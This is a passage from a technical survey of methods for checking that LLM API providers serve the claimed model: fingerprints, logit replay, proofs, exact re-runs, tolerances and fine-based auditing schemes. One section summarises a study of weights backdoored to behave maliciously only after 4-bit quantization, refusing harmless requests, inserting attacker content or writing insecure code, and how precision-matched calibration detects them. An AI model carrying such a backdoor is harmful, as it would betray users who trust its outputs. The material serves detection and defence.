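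Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 inexpensive endpoints and found at least one suitable prompt on 73% of them after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 78% after a longer search. They couldn't use the method on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because this also hid the first token. If a provider removed the noise from batching, fewer prompts would probably be suitable at temperature 0. Raising the temperature slightly makes more prompts suitable, but they are less sensitive.

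### A change is not a fraud

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, but could confirm the cause of only one. Together AI had announced in its public changelog that it was redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion. Log-probability tracking also flagged an endpoint at the provider Chutes where the tokens had new names but the same probabilities, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

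Both methods also miss a substitution made before the baseline was recorded. If a provider has always served an 8-bit version as the 16-bit model, the baseline comes from the 8-bit version, and every later check will match it. The verifier could take the baseline from another service it trusts, but then differences in hardware and software would again be detected as changes.

A steady result also doesn't show whether the provider has started to cut answers short, because both methods check only the first token. It applies to ordinary requests only if the provider treats them the same way as the few prompts these methods repeat.

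### Comparing resellers with the official service

A customer of a reseller can detect a substitution that was there from the start by comparing the reseller's service with the developer's own. *Real Money, Fake Models*, the March 2026 audit of resellers, covers "shadow APIs", which offer indirect access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including in countries where the developers don't sell it. Starting from the published code of conference papers, the researchers traced 17 such services to 187 academic papers. They found no verifiable information about who ran 15 of the 17.

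They then tested three of the services against the official ones. The largest gap was on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where the official Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly and the three resellers averaged 36.95%. The headline figure of 47.21% for the largest gap is in percentage points. The loss relative to the official score was 56%.

The audit also used LLMmap, a tool that sends a model specially designed questions and compares its answers with those of known models. This fingerprint uses only the text of the answers, not the model's activations. The audit tested eight models at each of the three resellers. In 11 of the 24 tests (45.83%), the closest match wasn't the claimed model. Each reseller failed at least two tests and passed at least three.

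LLMmap was right 96% of the time in a controlled trial. If it works as well on live services, it would make about one error in 24 tests, far fewer than the eleven failures found. But LLMmap can only name the closest model in its database, and some of its matches are hard to believe. It matched GPT-5 at two resellers to GLM-4-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. The accuracy of these services on competition mathematics fell only moderately, and such a small model could hardly have done that well. LLMmap also matched one reseller's Gemini-2.0-flash to Gemini-2.5-flash, which would mean that the reseller was supplying the more expensive model for less than the official price of the cheaper one.

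A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the provider ran the claimed model either. Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint check at all three resellers, even though its MedQA scores there had collapsed. The three scores were within a percentage point of each other, which suggests a common cause, such as a shared upstream supplier or a setting that all three handled differently from the official service. Customers received much worse answers either way, but the audit can't show whether the resellers had swapped the model.

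### Proving a small share of requests

A provider with secret weights could do the replay itself and prove the result. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, limit the cost by asking for proofs of only a few randomly chosen requests. The method has five steps:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the claimed model in full precision.
2. While it generates an answer, it records data about its logits, usually about a kilobyte per token, and sends the customer a hash of this record.
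3. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. After receiving an answer, it identifies itself and asks for a proof.
4. The provider replays the answer through the full-precision model. In a mixture-of-experts model, the replay also uses the recorded choice of experts.
5. The provider proves how far the recorded logits were from the replayed ones, without revealing the weights.

The auditor flags a request if too many of its tokens show a large total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities. The table gives the share of tokens with a distance above 0.1. The last column gives the share of requests that the auditor would flag with a false-alarm rate of at most one in 100,000. The ranges cover three sets of questions.

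| Claimed model | What the provider ran | Distances above 0.1 | Requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 16-bit, as claimed | 0.017% | – |
| | 8-bit version | 1.7% | 5.3–9.7% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 11% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16-bit, as claimed | 0.17% | – |
| | 8-bit version | 4.8% | 1.3–3.6% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 28% | 96–97% |

A check that catches only 1% of bad requests can still expose a cheating provider if the auditor makes enough requests. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check flags 1% of those. Each audited request then has a 0.001 probability of being flagged, and about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of at least one flag. To protect honest providers, Guo and colleagues suggest making 3,000 audits a day and rejecting a provider only after four flags in one day. The cheating provider in this example would reach four flags on about one day in three, and would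 almost certainly be rejected within a month.

The false-alarm rate is the weak point. Guo and colleagues tested each model on 900 prompts that they hadn't used to set the limits, and saw no false alarms. This shows only that the rate is probably below 0.33%. They estimate a rate of one in 100,000 by fitting a curve to the most extreme honest results and extrapolating. If the true rate were 0.33%, an honest provider would be flagged about ten times a day and fail almost every day.

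Recording and hashing the logits reduced the provider's throughput by 0.3 to 1.0%. The proofs are extra work, and each takes 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request. So 3,000 audits take as much time as answering 1.2 to 2.7 million requests, though on ordinary processors instead of GPUs. This is negligible for a service that answers a billion requests a day, but it would exceed the whole workload of one that answers a million.

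Even these times depend on trusted hardware. Guo and colleagues' prototype runs the replay in a trusted execution environment, Intel's TDX, although they present the method as working without trusted hardware. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted hardware, but it would require much more computation.

The guarantee also assumes that the provider wants to save computation, cheats on at least a tenth of requests, and can't recognise the auditor. The last condition is hard to meet, because the auditor reveals itself after every audit and has to return as an apparently new customer. The hash binds the provider only to the model it chose at the start, so someone else has to confirm that this is the advertised model.

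### Proving the computation that actually ran

Song, an independent researcher, designed FlashProve-Next, published in November 2026, to make individual answers verifiable without trusted hardware. The project is separate from Anthropic's FlashProve. FlashProve-Next works with the provider's own floating-point numbers, whereas Solberg's proofs need an integer-only version of the model.

The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. During inference, it records the inputs and outputs of each matrix product and attention step. It then commits to this record, and a random draw that it can't control selects a few steps to prove. For each one, the provider proves that recomputing the step from its recorded inputs gives a result close enough to the recorded output. Rounding errors don't build up from step to step, because each check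 starts from the numbers that the provider's hardware used.

The tolerance comes from a published bound on the rounding error of each operation. For a matrix product it is roughly

allowed error = γ × Σ|wᵢxᵢ| + u × |result|

where w are the weights and x the inputs. The first term covers rounding while the hardware adds up the products, and the second covers rounding when it stores the result. Take a sum of 1,024 products in which the positive ones total 100 and the negative ones −99.9. The result is 0.1. With fp32 addition and bf16 storage, γ is about 0.0000076 and u is 0.0039, so the allowed error is about 0.0019, or 2% of the result. If all the products were positive and added up to 0.1, the allowed error would be only 0.4%. A single percentage for all cases would either reject honest results after heavy cancellation or be needlessly loose elsewhere.

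Song checked 392,928 honest steps from two small models, and all were within their limits, but this required a change to the software. With PyTorch's default settings, some sums use bf16 for intermediate results, and errors reached 31 to 39 times the allowed amount, so an honest provider would fail. Switching to fp32 for these sums and for the logits reduced throughput by 1 to 3%. The provider also has to adopt the protocol's sampling rule.

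A valid proof shows that the provider holds a record of a computation that largely follows the published configuration and leads to this answer. "Largely" means that, by default, less than half of the computing work may be outside the tolerance and less than half of the tokens may break the sampling rule. If at least half of the computation is bad, the probability that 105 random samples all miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would succeed with a probability of about 2⁻⁴¹. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth requires 691 samples and about 6.6 times the resources per proof.

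Most ways of saving money affect nearly every step, so the high default limit matters less than it seems. In a simulation with 8-bit weights, every quantized matrix product was outside its limits. These products made up 68% of the computation, and the share rose to 100% under the protocol's accounting, which also counts later steps that depend on bad ones. Song lists some savings that the proof doesn't rule out, such as skipping parts of long texts that receive very little attention.

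FlashProve-Next is still slow. For Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, proving one answer took 570 seconds on a GPU, about 103 times as long as generating it. The proof was 8 mebibytes and took 10.8 seconds to check on a CPU. This version used 153 samples and allows a larger chance of error than the default. It is secure only if the client or an auditor supplies the random seed after the provider has committed to its record. Song has not yet finished proving that this faster version keeps the weights and hidden text secret. For a model with 30 billion parameters, Song proved only a component of the computation. That proof made the relevant weights public and was not linked to the answer served.

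Proving an answer takes 103 times as much computing as generating it, so Song suggests proving at most 1% of answers, chosen at random. Even this would roughly double the provider's computing. The real increase is probably larger, because the 103-fold figure is relative to a GPU that generates one answer at a time, and a busy server generates many at once.

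## How much cheating fits inside the allowance for honest noise?

Nearly every check described so far accepts some disagreement between the provider's numbers and the verifier's. The tolerance must allow for the differences among all the machines the verifier regards as honest, so it also allows any substitution that changes the numbers no more than that.

### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose a verifier averages the scores of 1,000 tokens at a time. Honest batches from the same type of GPU as the verifier's average 0.010, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Batches from a provider with an 8-bit KV cache average 0.030, with the same standard deviation. If both sets of averages are normally distributed, a cut-off at 0.0193 flags 1% of the honest batches and misses 0.4% of the 8-bit ones.

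The verifier then accepts another GPU type, on which honest batches average 0.022. To keep false alarms at 1% there, it has to raise the cut-off to 0.0313. The new cut-off is above the average for the 8-bit cache, so 63% of the dishonest batches now pass.

Larger batches would solve this problem. With 10,000 tokens, the standard deviation falls to about 0.0013 and the curves separate again. But if honest batches on the new GPU averaged 0.030 or more, no number of tokens would help, because averaging over more tokens narrows the curves without moving their centres.

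### Which machines count as honest

Karvonen and colleagues measured how much this matters for Token-DiFR, which scores how far the provider's token was from being the verifier's own choice. Matched calibration uses trusted runs with the same GPU type, number of GPUs and serving software as the provider, while mixed calibration uses trusted runs from several setups. The verifier always replayed the answers with vLLM on a single H200 GPU.

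For each of two models, the "top 1%" columns give the score that only 1% of tokens exceed, leaving out tokens that the verifier's top-k and top-p filters exclude. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the average score when each excluded token counts as 5.

| What the provider ran | Qwen3-8B, top 1% | Qwen3-30B-A3B, top 1% | Qwen3-30B-A3B, excluded tokens | Qwen3-30B-A3B, average |
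|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same setup as the verifier | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01% | 0.00 |
| Four H200s | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.11% | 0.01 |
| One A100 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.11% | 0.03 |
| HuggingFace software, one H200 | 0.00 | 2.26 | 0.24% | 0.07 |
| 8-bit weights | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.27% | 0.02 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.40% | 0.04 |
| 4-bit weights | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.14% | 0.11 |

For Qwen3-8B, the honest setups all look alike, and even 8-bit weights stand out from them. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are similar, so mixing the setups hardly affects detection for either model.

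For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, honest and faulty setups overlap. Karvonen and colleagues say the honest HuggingFace setup differs from vLLM about as much as a compressed cache does, but their table shows a more mixed result. The verifier's filters excluded fewer tokens from the HuggingFace setup than from the compressed cache, yet the HuggingFace setup's average score is higher, and its top 1% of scores exceeds even that of 4-bit weights. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model's architecture or details of the software caused this.

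As the averages suggest, Token-DiFR could still detect the 8-bit cache when the honest pool contained only vLLM setups, including the A100. It could no longer detect the smallest faults, which it had found with matched calibration. Once HuggingFace runs were added to the pool, the 8-bit cache also became hard to distinguish, but Token-DiFR could still detect 4-bit weights. The 8-bit weights have nearly the same average as an honest A100, so this score would probably separate them poorly too.

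*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* roughly ranks factors by how much they change a model's numbers. Number format comes first, followed by attention software, GPU type, and smaller factors such as batch size. This ranking fits the two 8B models, but for Qwen3-30B-A3B, changing the software can affect the numbers more than using an 8-bit format.

Karvonen and colleagues left the HuggingFace runs out of their main honest pool because they considered the difference too large to accept as noise. An operator who runs the right weights in HuggingFace's software would therefore fail the check. Whether this is a false alarm depends on whether the claimed configuration names the serving software, a choice they leave to the user. Their simpler calibration method instead treats anything up to the effect of an 8-bit cache as noise, so it deliberately accepts an 8-bit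 cache.

Matched calibration avoids the choice, but the verifier needs access to the provider's type of GPU and needs to know which setup handled each request. A provider with a mixed fleet may not record this. If the verifier relies on the provider to report the setup, the provider is in effect choosing its own tolerance.

### Fingerprints across different GPUs

Fingerprints are also less useful when the two sides use different hardware. When both used H200s, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 0.56 to detect an 8-bit cache on Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.999. When the provider used an A100 instead, they needed 7.25 and 32 bytes. For a 1,000-token answer, that is about 7 and 32 kilobytes, more than the text itself usually takes up.

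| Target AUC, A100 provider and H200 verifier | Activation-DiFR, bytes per token | TOPLOC, bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.4 | 7.25 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 14.5 |
| 0.999 | 7.25 | 32 |
| 0.9999 | 30 | 54 |

These figures are for decisions based on 32 tokens, so a verifier could also send less data per token and wait for more text. Activation-DiFR still needs far less text than Token-DiFR. Against a mixed honest pool, Activation-DiFR's AUC for detecting the 8-bit cache was 0.93 with 8 tokens and 0.998 with 16, counting only cut-offs with fewer than 1% false alarms.

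Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC has the same difficulty with 8-bit computation. In preliminary experiments they could distinguish fp8 from bf16, but only by a small margin. They expect reliable detection only if both sides use the same hardware and attention software. They suggest predicting how unstable the computation will be for each answer and setting that answer's tolerance accordingly. They didn't test compressed caches.

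TOPLOC's experiments with fp32 show that cheating is much easier to detect when the claimed format is more precise. TOPLOC allows an average mantissa difference of 256 steps for fp32 and 10 for bf16. Because an fp32 mantissa has 8.4 million steps and a bf16 mantissa only 128, the fp32 limit is about 2,500 times as strict relative to the mantissa's range. When the provider used bf16 and the verifier fp32, the average difference was at least 27,892 steps, over 100 times the limit. In bf16, the worst honest average was already 6.3 of the 10 steps allowed, which leaves little room between honest noise and the differences caused by fp8.

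A provider that claimed to use bf16 but computed in fp32 passed the check. This is harmless to most customers, since the provider did more work than it promised, but it shows that passing doesn't prove which format the provider used.

### Precision belongs in the claim

If a verifier compares an openly sold 4-bit service with a full-precision model, the score includes the effect of the 4-bit weights even though the provider has done nothing wrong. This is why Token-DiFR flagged honest 4-bit services in the 2026 workshop paper *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level*.

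The paper studies an attack in which someone prepares weights that behave normally at full precision but maliciously after quantization. The malicious versions refused harmless requests, inserted content the attacker chose, or wrote insecure code. The experiments covered three small models and two 4-bit formats, NF4 and FP4. When the check used a full-precision reference, a flag didn't show whether the provider was running a clean 4-bit model or a malicious one.

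The remedy was precision-matched calibration, which compares a 4-bit service with a trusted 4-bit copy of the model. Both then have the same quantization error, so the remaining difference is mostly in the weights. With this change, the test raised no false alarms on clean models and flagged every malicious one.

A claim that names only the model therefore leaves the verifier without a good tolerance. A tolerance loose enough to accept 4-bit versions will probably accept every 8-bit version too, and a tighter one will flag honest 4-bit providers. The claim should also specify which 4-bit format the provider uses, because NF4 and FP4 space their 16 possible values differently, so the same original weight can end up with different values. It should specify the KV cache's format too, which may differ from that of the weights.

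### A separate limit for each operation

A single tolerance on the model's final output has to allow for noise from every layer. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead sets a limit for each operation, such as a matrix product or a normalization. The models it tested have 1,000 to 5,000 operations. Both parties agree on an operation's inputs before checking its output, so noise from earlier operations doesn't count, as in Song's FlashProve-Next.

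Each operation has two limits. The theoretical one is a rounding bound of the kind FlashProve-Next uses, which allows an error of up to γ × Σ|xᵢ| in a sum of n numbers xᵢ. In the worst case, where every rounding error goes in the same direction, γ is about (n − 1)u, where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding (about 0.00000006 in fp32). If the errors are independent and equally likely to go up or down, they partly cancel, and γ ≈ 4u√(n − 1) is enough with a probability of at least 99.93%. For 4,096 numbers, the worst-case γ is 0.00024 and the probabilistic one is 0.000015, which is 16 times as strict.

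Yao and colleagues set the measured limit by running 50 sample inputs on four types of GPU. For each operation, they compare the outputs of every pair of GPUs and record the distribution of the differences. They take the largest value at each point of the distribution and multiply it by three as a safety margin. On language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

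A dispute then narrows the disagreement down to one operation:

1. The model's owner publishes hashes of the weights and the list of operations, together with the measured limits. The provider publishes a hash of each request and its result.
2. A verifier repeats the computation. If the results differ by more than the measured limits, it opens a dispute.
3. The provider divides the computation into consecutive parts and commits to the results at the boundaries. The verifier identifies the first part whose output is outside the limits, and so accepts everything before it.
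4. They divide that part again, and continue until only one operation is left.
5. If its output lies outside the theoretical limit, the provider loses. Otherwise a committee repeats this one operation and votes according to the measured limits.

For Qwen3-8B, repeatedly splitting the computation in two took 13 rounds. The verifier's extra work was between half a pass and one full pass through the model. The committee does little work, but a majority of its members must be honest.

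### What can still fit inside the limits

Yao and colleagues also tested whether many small changes, each within its limit, could add up to a different answer. The simulated provider knew the model, the input and all the limits. It used an optimisation method to search for small changes to the intermediate results that would make a chosen target beat the model's first choice. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, and the ranges cover targets at different distances from the first choice. BERT-large classifies text, ResNet-152 classifies images, and Qwen3-8B predicts the next token.

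| Limits in force | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, with the safety margin | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Theoretical, probabilistic | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Theoretical, worst case | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |

The theoretical limits alone are too loose for a language model, which is why TAO needs the committee. The measured limits raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.3%.

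The 0% for Qwen3-8B doesn't establish that the limits protect the choice of token when the top two candidates are close. The attack study chose its target tokens at random from five ranges of distance. Even in the nearest range, the reported changes imply that the target's logit was typically about 18 below that of the most likely token. With the measured limits, the attack reduced that gap by about 2. Cooper and colleagues' measurements show that the gap between the two most likely tokens is often much smaller than 18.

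Yao and colleagues propose a fixed tie-break rule for tokens whose logits are nearly equal, but the attack study didn't test it. Attacks of this kind save the provider no computation, so they are useful for altering an answer but not for cutting costs. The study also didn't test quantized weights, which Yao and colleagues expect to fall far outside even the theoretical limits.

All of these results are for fp32. The settings that make the provider's own runs repeatable added only 0.3% to the response time of Qwen3-8B compared with ordinary fp32. But most providers use 16 bits or fewer, and switching from 16 bits to fp32 would double the memory needed for the weights. New GPUs or software libraries also require new measurements, because an honest provider might otherwise exceed the old limits.

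### Making every run add up in the same order

Without noise, the check would need no tolerance. Batch-invariant kernels remove one of the main sources of noise by adding numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests share the GPU. Thinking Machines Lab, which developed a set of these kernels, reports that a test took 26 seconds with vLLM's normal kernels, 55 with its first deterministic version and 42 after it improved the attention kernel. The final version lost 38% of the original throughput. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* gives a figure of 20% for this work, which seems to refer to matrix products alone.

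LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for the serving program SGLang that combines batch-invariant kernels with the program's usual time-saving techniques. *LLM-42* measured a 24 to 36% loss of throughput in this mode with Llama-3.1-8B on H100 GPUs. Much of the loss comes from giving up methods that speed up small batches, such as splitting one long sum among several processors. For one matrix product, the normal kernel reached 527 trillion operations per second and the batch-invariant kernel reached 194 trillion.

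The slowdown affects every request in a batch, even if only one customer needs a reproducible answer. In one test, ten ordinary requests together produced 845 tokens a second. An eleventh ordinary request raised the total to 931, but an eleventh that required determinism cut it to 415.

Better kernels may reduce the overhead considerably. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification*, DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the batch-invariant kernels it wrote for its V4 models. But these kernels remove only the effect of the batch. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a verifier also needs the same type of hardware and the same software as the provider to check for exact equality.

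### Decoding quickly and checking afterwards

*LLM-42* keeps the normal fast kernels and corrects their occasional effects on the text. It relies on two facts: rounding rarely changes a token, and most kernels always add numbers in the same order for inputs of the same size. The server works in three steps:

1. It generates a few dozen tokens in the usual way, in batches of any size, and holds them back from the customer.
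2. It feeds these tokens through the same model in one pass of a fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order.
3. It releases the tokens up to the first mismatch, uses the second pass's token there, and generates the rest again. It also replaces the cached results with those from the second pass.

For example, if the server has generated "Paris is a large city" and the second pass gives "big" instead of "large", the server keeps "Paris is a big" and continues from there. If the server did not replace the cache, differences from the fast pass could still affect later tokens.

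Checking tokens in larger groups is faster because it makes better use of the GPU. For a single request, checking took up to 0.75 milliseconds per token with small groups and 0.05 with groups of 512. But a mismatch in a larger group discards more work, so the server had to generate 46% extra tokens with groups of 256, compared with 6.8% with groups of 32. *LLM-42* therefore checks small groups from several requests in the same pass.

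When every request had to be deterministic, this method was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. Repeated work never exceeded 11% of the tokens. In the test with eleven requests, one of which needed determinism, the server produced 911 tokens a second, compared with 931 for ordinary service.

The method still needs a particular attention kernel setting for the second pass, a sampler that produces the same random numbers from the same seed each time, and, for models split across several GPUs, a way to add partial results in a fixed order. The provider's own check is no evidence to anyone else, so an outside verifier would have to repeat the second pass with the same group size on the same type of GPU. The server also applies the method only to requests that ask for it, so a provider could tell these requests apart from ordinary ones.

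### Reproducing the noise

A verifier can also leave the noise in place and reproduce it exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* shows that unmodified vLLM and HuggingFace software gives identical bits each time if the conditions are the same. Two physical GPUs of the same type also agreed. The contents of the other requests in a batch never made a difference, although their number often did. To repeat a computation, the verifier needs a record of:

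- the type of GPU;
- the exact weights, in the number format that the provider used;
- how the provider split the model across GPUs, for reading the prompt and for generating the answer;
- the versions of all relevant software, including any custom kernels;
- the batch size at each pass through the model.

Most of this rarely changes, and the batch size is only one number per pass, so keeping the record barely slows the provider down. If a server reads some prompts and generates other answers in the same pass, it must also record each request's phase and length.

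Updating CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed the activations of Qwen2.5-7B by 1 to 5%, while updating from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100. A tolerance that covers both 11.8 and 12.1 has to allow for a shift of several percent. With an exact record that includes the software versions, the verifier can require every bit of the activations to match. A short hash of them is then enough, and even a slight change to the weights or the cache will almost certainly show up.

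With some kernels for quantized models, however, not even the provider can repeat the result, because several processors add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a later version of the model that led Moonshot AI to test its vendors, was the only model in these experiments to have this problem in its standard form. Qwen3-8B had it with one kernel for 4-bit weights but not with another, so a provider can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a different kernel.

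Exact checking can also remove the speed advantage of replay. A replay rounds differently from token-by-token generation, so a verifier with a GPU may have to repeat the far slower generation steps with batches of the recorded size.

The verifier may not need the same GPU as the provider. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* describes a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU. It adds numbers in the same order as each GPU kernel and looks up the GPU's results for one function in a 4-gigabyte table. For one attention block of Qwen3-4B, the program matched the GPU in all 71 million intermediate values compared.

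This is slow, but a verifier needs to check only a small sample. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, checking 3,200 requests a day, each 6,000 tokens long, would take about three large server processors at their normal speed. Imitating the GPU multiplies that number by at least ten. The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, although the paper argues that they need no new kinds of arithmetic. It also doesn't cover some proprietary kernels that Nvidia's library occasionally uses for texts of under 250 tokens on H100 GPUs.

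Exact checking removes the tolerance for a provider that uses standard software and is willing to share its records. Other providers would have to disclose their custom kernels, and the verifier would have to run or imitate each version. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because customers want to compare providers with different hardware and software.

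## When do random re-runs and fines make honesty pay?

Even a light check takes some compute, so a verifier will usually check only a small share of requests. Fines can still make cheating unprofitable if the fine for one failed check is more than the provider saves by substituting another model on many requests, even though most substitutions go undetected.

### How large the fine has to be

Suppose a provider saves s on each request that it answers with a cheaper model. After it has answered, the verifier checks the request with probability p. The check flags a substituted answer with probability d and an honest one with probability f, the false-alarm rate. Each flag costs the provider a fine F. Compared with honest service that never incurs a fine, the provider's average result per request is s − pdF if it cheats and −pfF if it doesn't. Honesty pays if

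p(d − f)F > s

With p = 1%, d = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the fine must exceed s / (0.01 × 0.89), or about 112 times the saving. If a substitution saves a tenth of a cent, a fine of 12 cents is enough.

False alarms weaken the deterrent, because a provider that expects fines anyway has less to lose by cheating. They also cost honest providers money. With the smallest sufficient fine, an honest provider pays an average of

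pfF = s × f / (d − f)

per request. The audit probability cancels out, so checking fewer requests and raising the fine leaves this average unchanged, although the losses become rarer and larger. The table assumes that the verifier checks 1% of requests.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Smallest fine | Honest provider's average fines per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 112 × the saving | 1.1% of the saving |
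| 90% | 10% | 125 × | 12.5% |
| 60% | 20% | 250 × | 50% |
| 5% | 0.001% | 2,000 × | 0.02% |

The last row is close to what Guo and colleagues estimate for detecting an 8-bit version of Llama-3-70B. Their check misses about 19 of 20 substitutions, but honest providers fare far better under it than under a check that catches 90% and raises false alarms 10% of the time. When a check leads to fines, it is therefore worth giving up a lot of sensitivity to keep false alarms rare, provided the verifier can collect the larger fine.

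A verifier could also repeat a failed check before imposing a fine. This helps if the false alarms are random. But if an honest provider's GPU or software produces results outside the tolerance, the provider will probably fail the second check too.

### Cheating on a share of requests

If the provider pays a fine for each flagged request, cheating less often doesn't make cheating profitable. Substituting another model on a share q of requests changes the provider's average profit by q(s − p(d − f)F), which is negative for every q above zero as long as s < p(d − f)F.

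A platform may also want to identify a cheating provider and exclude it. If each audited request gets its own verdict, n audits catch at least one substituted answer with probability

1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ

With q = 5%, d = 0.9 and n = 100, a cheating provider has a 99% chance of getting at least one flag. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest provider has a 63% chance of getting one too, so the platform can't exclude a provider after a single flag. If it excludes providers after five flags in 100 audits, it wrongly excludes an honest provider 0.3% of the time but catches the cheating one only 64% of the time. If it excludes them after ten flags in 300 audits, it wrongly excludes the honest provider about 0.1% of the time and catches the cheating one about 97% of the time.

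A check that works only on averages needs far more data than one that gives a separate verdict on each audited request. If the provider substitutes another model on a fraction q of requests, the sample needed for an average-based check grows roughly as 1/q², as it does for Model Equality Testing. For example, if 1,000 tokens are enough to detect full substitution, detecting substitution on 5% of requests takes about 400,000. With separate verdicts, the number of audits needed grows only as 1/q.

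TOPLOC's fingerprints, encrypted sentinels and exact comparisons of re-runs check each request separately. SVIP does too, but its false-alarm rate is 3 to 5% per prompt, so the customer has to combine about 30 results. Model Equality Testing, the rank test and questions with few possible answers compare whole sets of answers, so they need larger samples.

Token-DiFR can belong to either group, depending on the fault. A single answer can be enough to detect a wrong sampling seed. But to detect a subtle fault, such as an 8-bit KV cache, the verifier may have to average over many answers, and a provider that compresses the cache for only some of them is much harder to detect.

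### Proof of Sampling

Many blockchain systems accept a result unless somebody challenges it, and pay the challenger for finding fraud. This creates the verifier's dilemma. If nobody cheats, checking costs money and earns nothing, so verifiers stop checking and cheating becomes profitable again.

Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, calculate how often providers will cheat and verifiers will check. In their example, computing an answer costs C, the provider earns 1.2C and has deposited 150C, and a verifier gains 100C by exposing a fraud. The verifier breaks even on checking if one answer in 101 is fraudulent. The provider breaks even on cheating if verifiers check 0.66% of its answers. The two sides settle at these rates, so about 1% of all answers are undetected frauds.

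Zhang and Wang work at Hyperbolic, the company that also took part in developing SVIP. Their remedy is to make checks compulsory and random. For language models, the protocol works as follows:

1. The network picks a provider at random. It answers the request and signs the answer and its hash.
2. With probability p, the network picks a second provider at random, and the customer sends it the same request. The second provider doesn't see the first answer.
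3. If the two hashes match, both providers earn the normal payment R.
4. If they differ, all the nodes in the network vote on who was honest, and a result needs two thirds of the votes. A dishonest provider loses its deposit B, an honest one earns R, and the customer gets compensation.

The second provider earns R even if it never finds a fraud, so it has a reason to do the work when everyone is honest. It can't just approve the first answer, because it has to supply its own. The general version of the protocol allows several verifiers, who learn each other's identities only after the network selects them.

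Zhang and Wang prove that honesty is the only Nash equilibrium in pure strategies if

p > C / ((1 − r)(R + B))

where r is the share of nodes that the provider controls. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no participant could do better by changing only its own. The formula is the basic condition with different letters. A provider that does no work saves C, and if the network catches it, it loses both the payment and the deposit. The detection rate is 1 − r, because a second provider under the same control would cover up the fraud, and the false-alarm rate is zero. In the example, with r = 10%, p must exceed 1 / (0.9 × 151.2), or 0.735%. The extra computing is then also less than 1%.

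### What if honest answers differ?

The proof assumes that honest answers match exactly, so an honest provider is never fined. Zhang and Wang therefore require fixed-point arithmetic or software that imitates floating-point arithmetic identically on every machine, and they give both providers the same random seed. This makes comparing hashes reliable, but it rules out the fast GPU arithmetic that providers normally use.

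The scheme would fail on ordinary GPUs because two honest providers would often give different answers to the same request. If a share f of audits of honest providers ended in a fine, an honest provider in the example would lose an average of f × C per request. Its profit per request is 0.2C, so a false-alarm rate of 20% would eliminate that profit.

Exact arithmetic also lets two providers pass the comparison if they independently switch to the same public 8-bit version of the model, because their answers will be identical. If most of the network did this, an honest provider's answer would differ from the majority's, and it might lose the vote. Zhang and Wang's proof that honesty is the only equilibrium depends partly on excluding this case. It assumes that two providers who aren't colluding never give matching answers unless both are honest.

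*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that still compares outputs exactly but runs on ordinary GPUs. Each request specifies the GPU type, the software versions and the seed, and the service uses kernels that always add numbers in the same order. A re-run on the same type of GPU should therefore give the same bytes. The provider publishes a signed receipt and an encrypted copy of the request and answer. For a limited time, anyone can demand a re-run, which a committee of verifiers runs inside trusted hardware to keep the text private.

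Alves and colleagues emphasise that a single honest re-run is enough to reveal a wrong answer, but punishing the provider requires a two-thirds vote of the committee. The design assumes that honest parties hold at least two thirds of the verifiers' deposits. Re-runs happen only if somebody asks for one, so the audit probability p depends on how many customers or watchdogs bother to ask, which brings back the verifier's dilemma. Alves and colleagues suggest cheap background audits by a few randomly chosen verifiers, but these can only prompt someone to start a formal challenge, not impose fines.

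### VeriLLM: checking the verifiers

Wang and colleagues designed VeriLLM for networks whose operators have different hardware, which makes exact matches impossible. Verifiers instead check whether numbers agree within a tolerance and report a verdict. A lazy verifier could always report that everything was fine without checking, a problem that VeriLLM has to solve and Proof of Sampling avoids.

The network divides the model into segments of consecutive layers, and several nodes hold a copy of each segment. A scheduler assigns one provider and several verifiers to each segment. It uses a verifiable random function, which produces a random number together with a proof that the scheduler didn't choose the number itself. A check then has five steps:

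1. While generating the answer, the provider signs a hash of its activations for each token. The hash is a Merkle root, which binds it to the whole set of numbers but lets it reveal individual ones later with a short proof.
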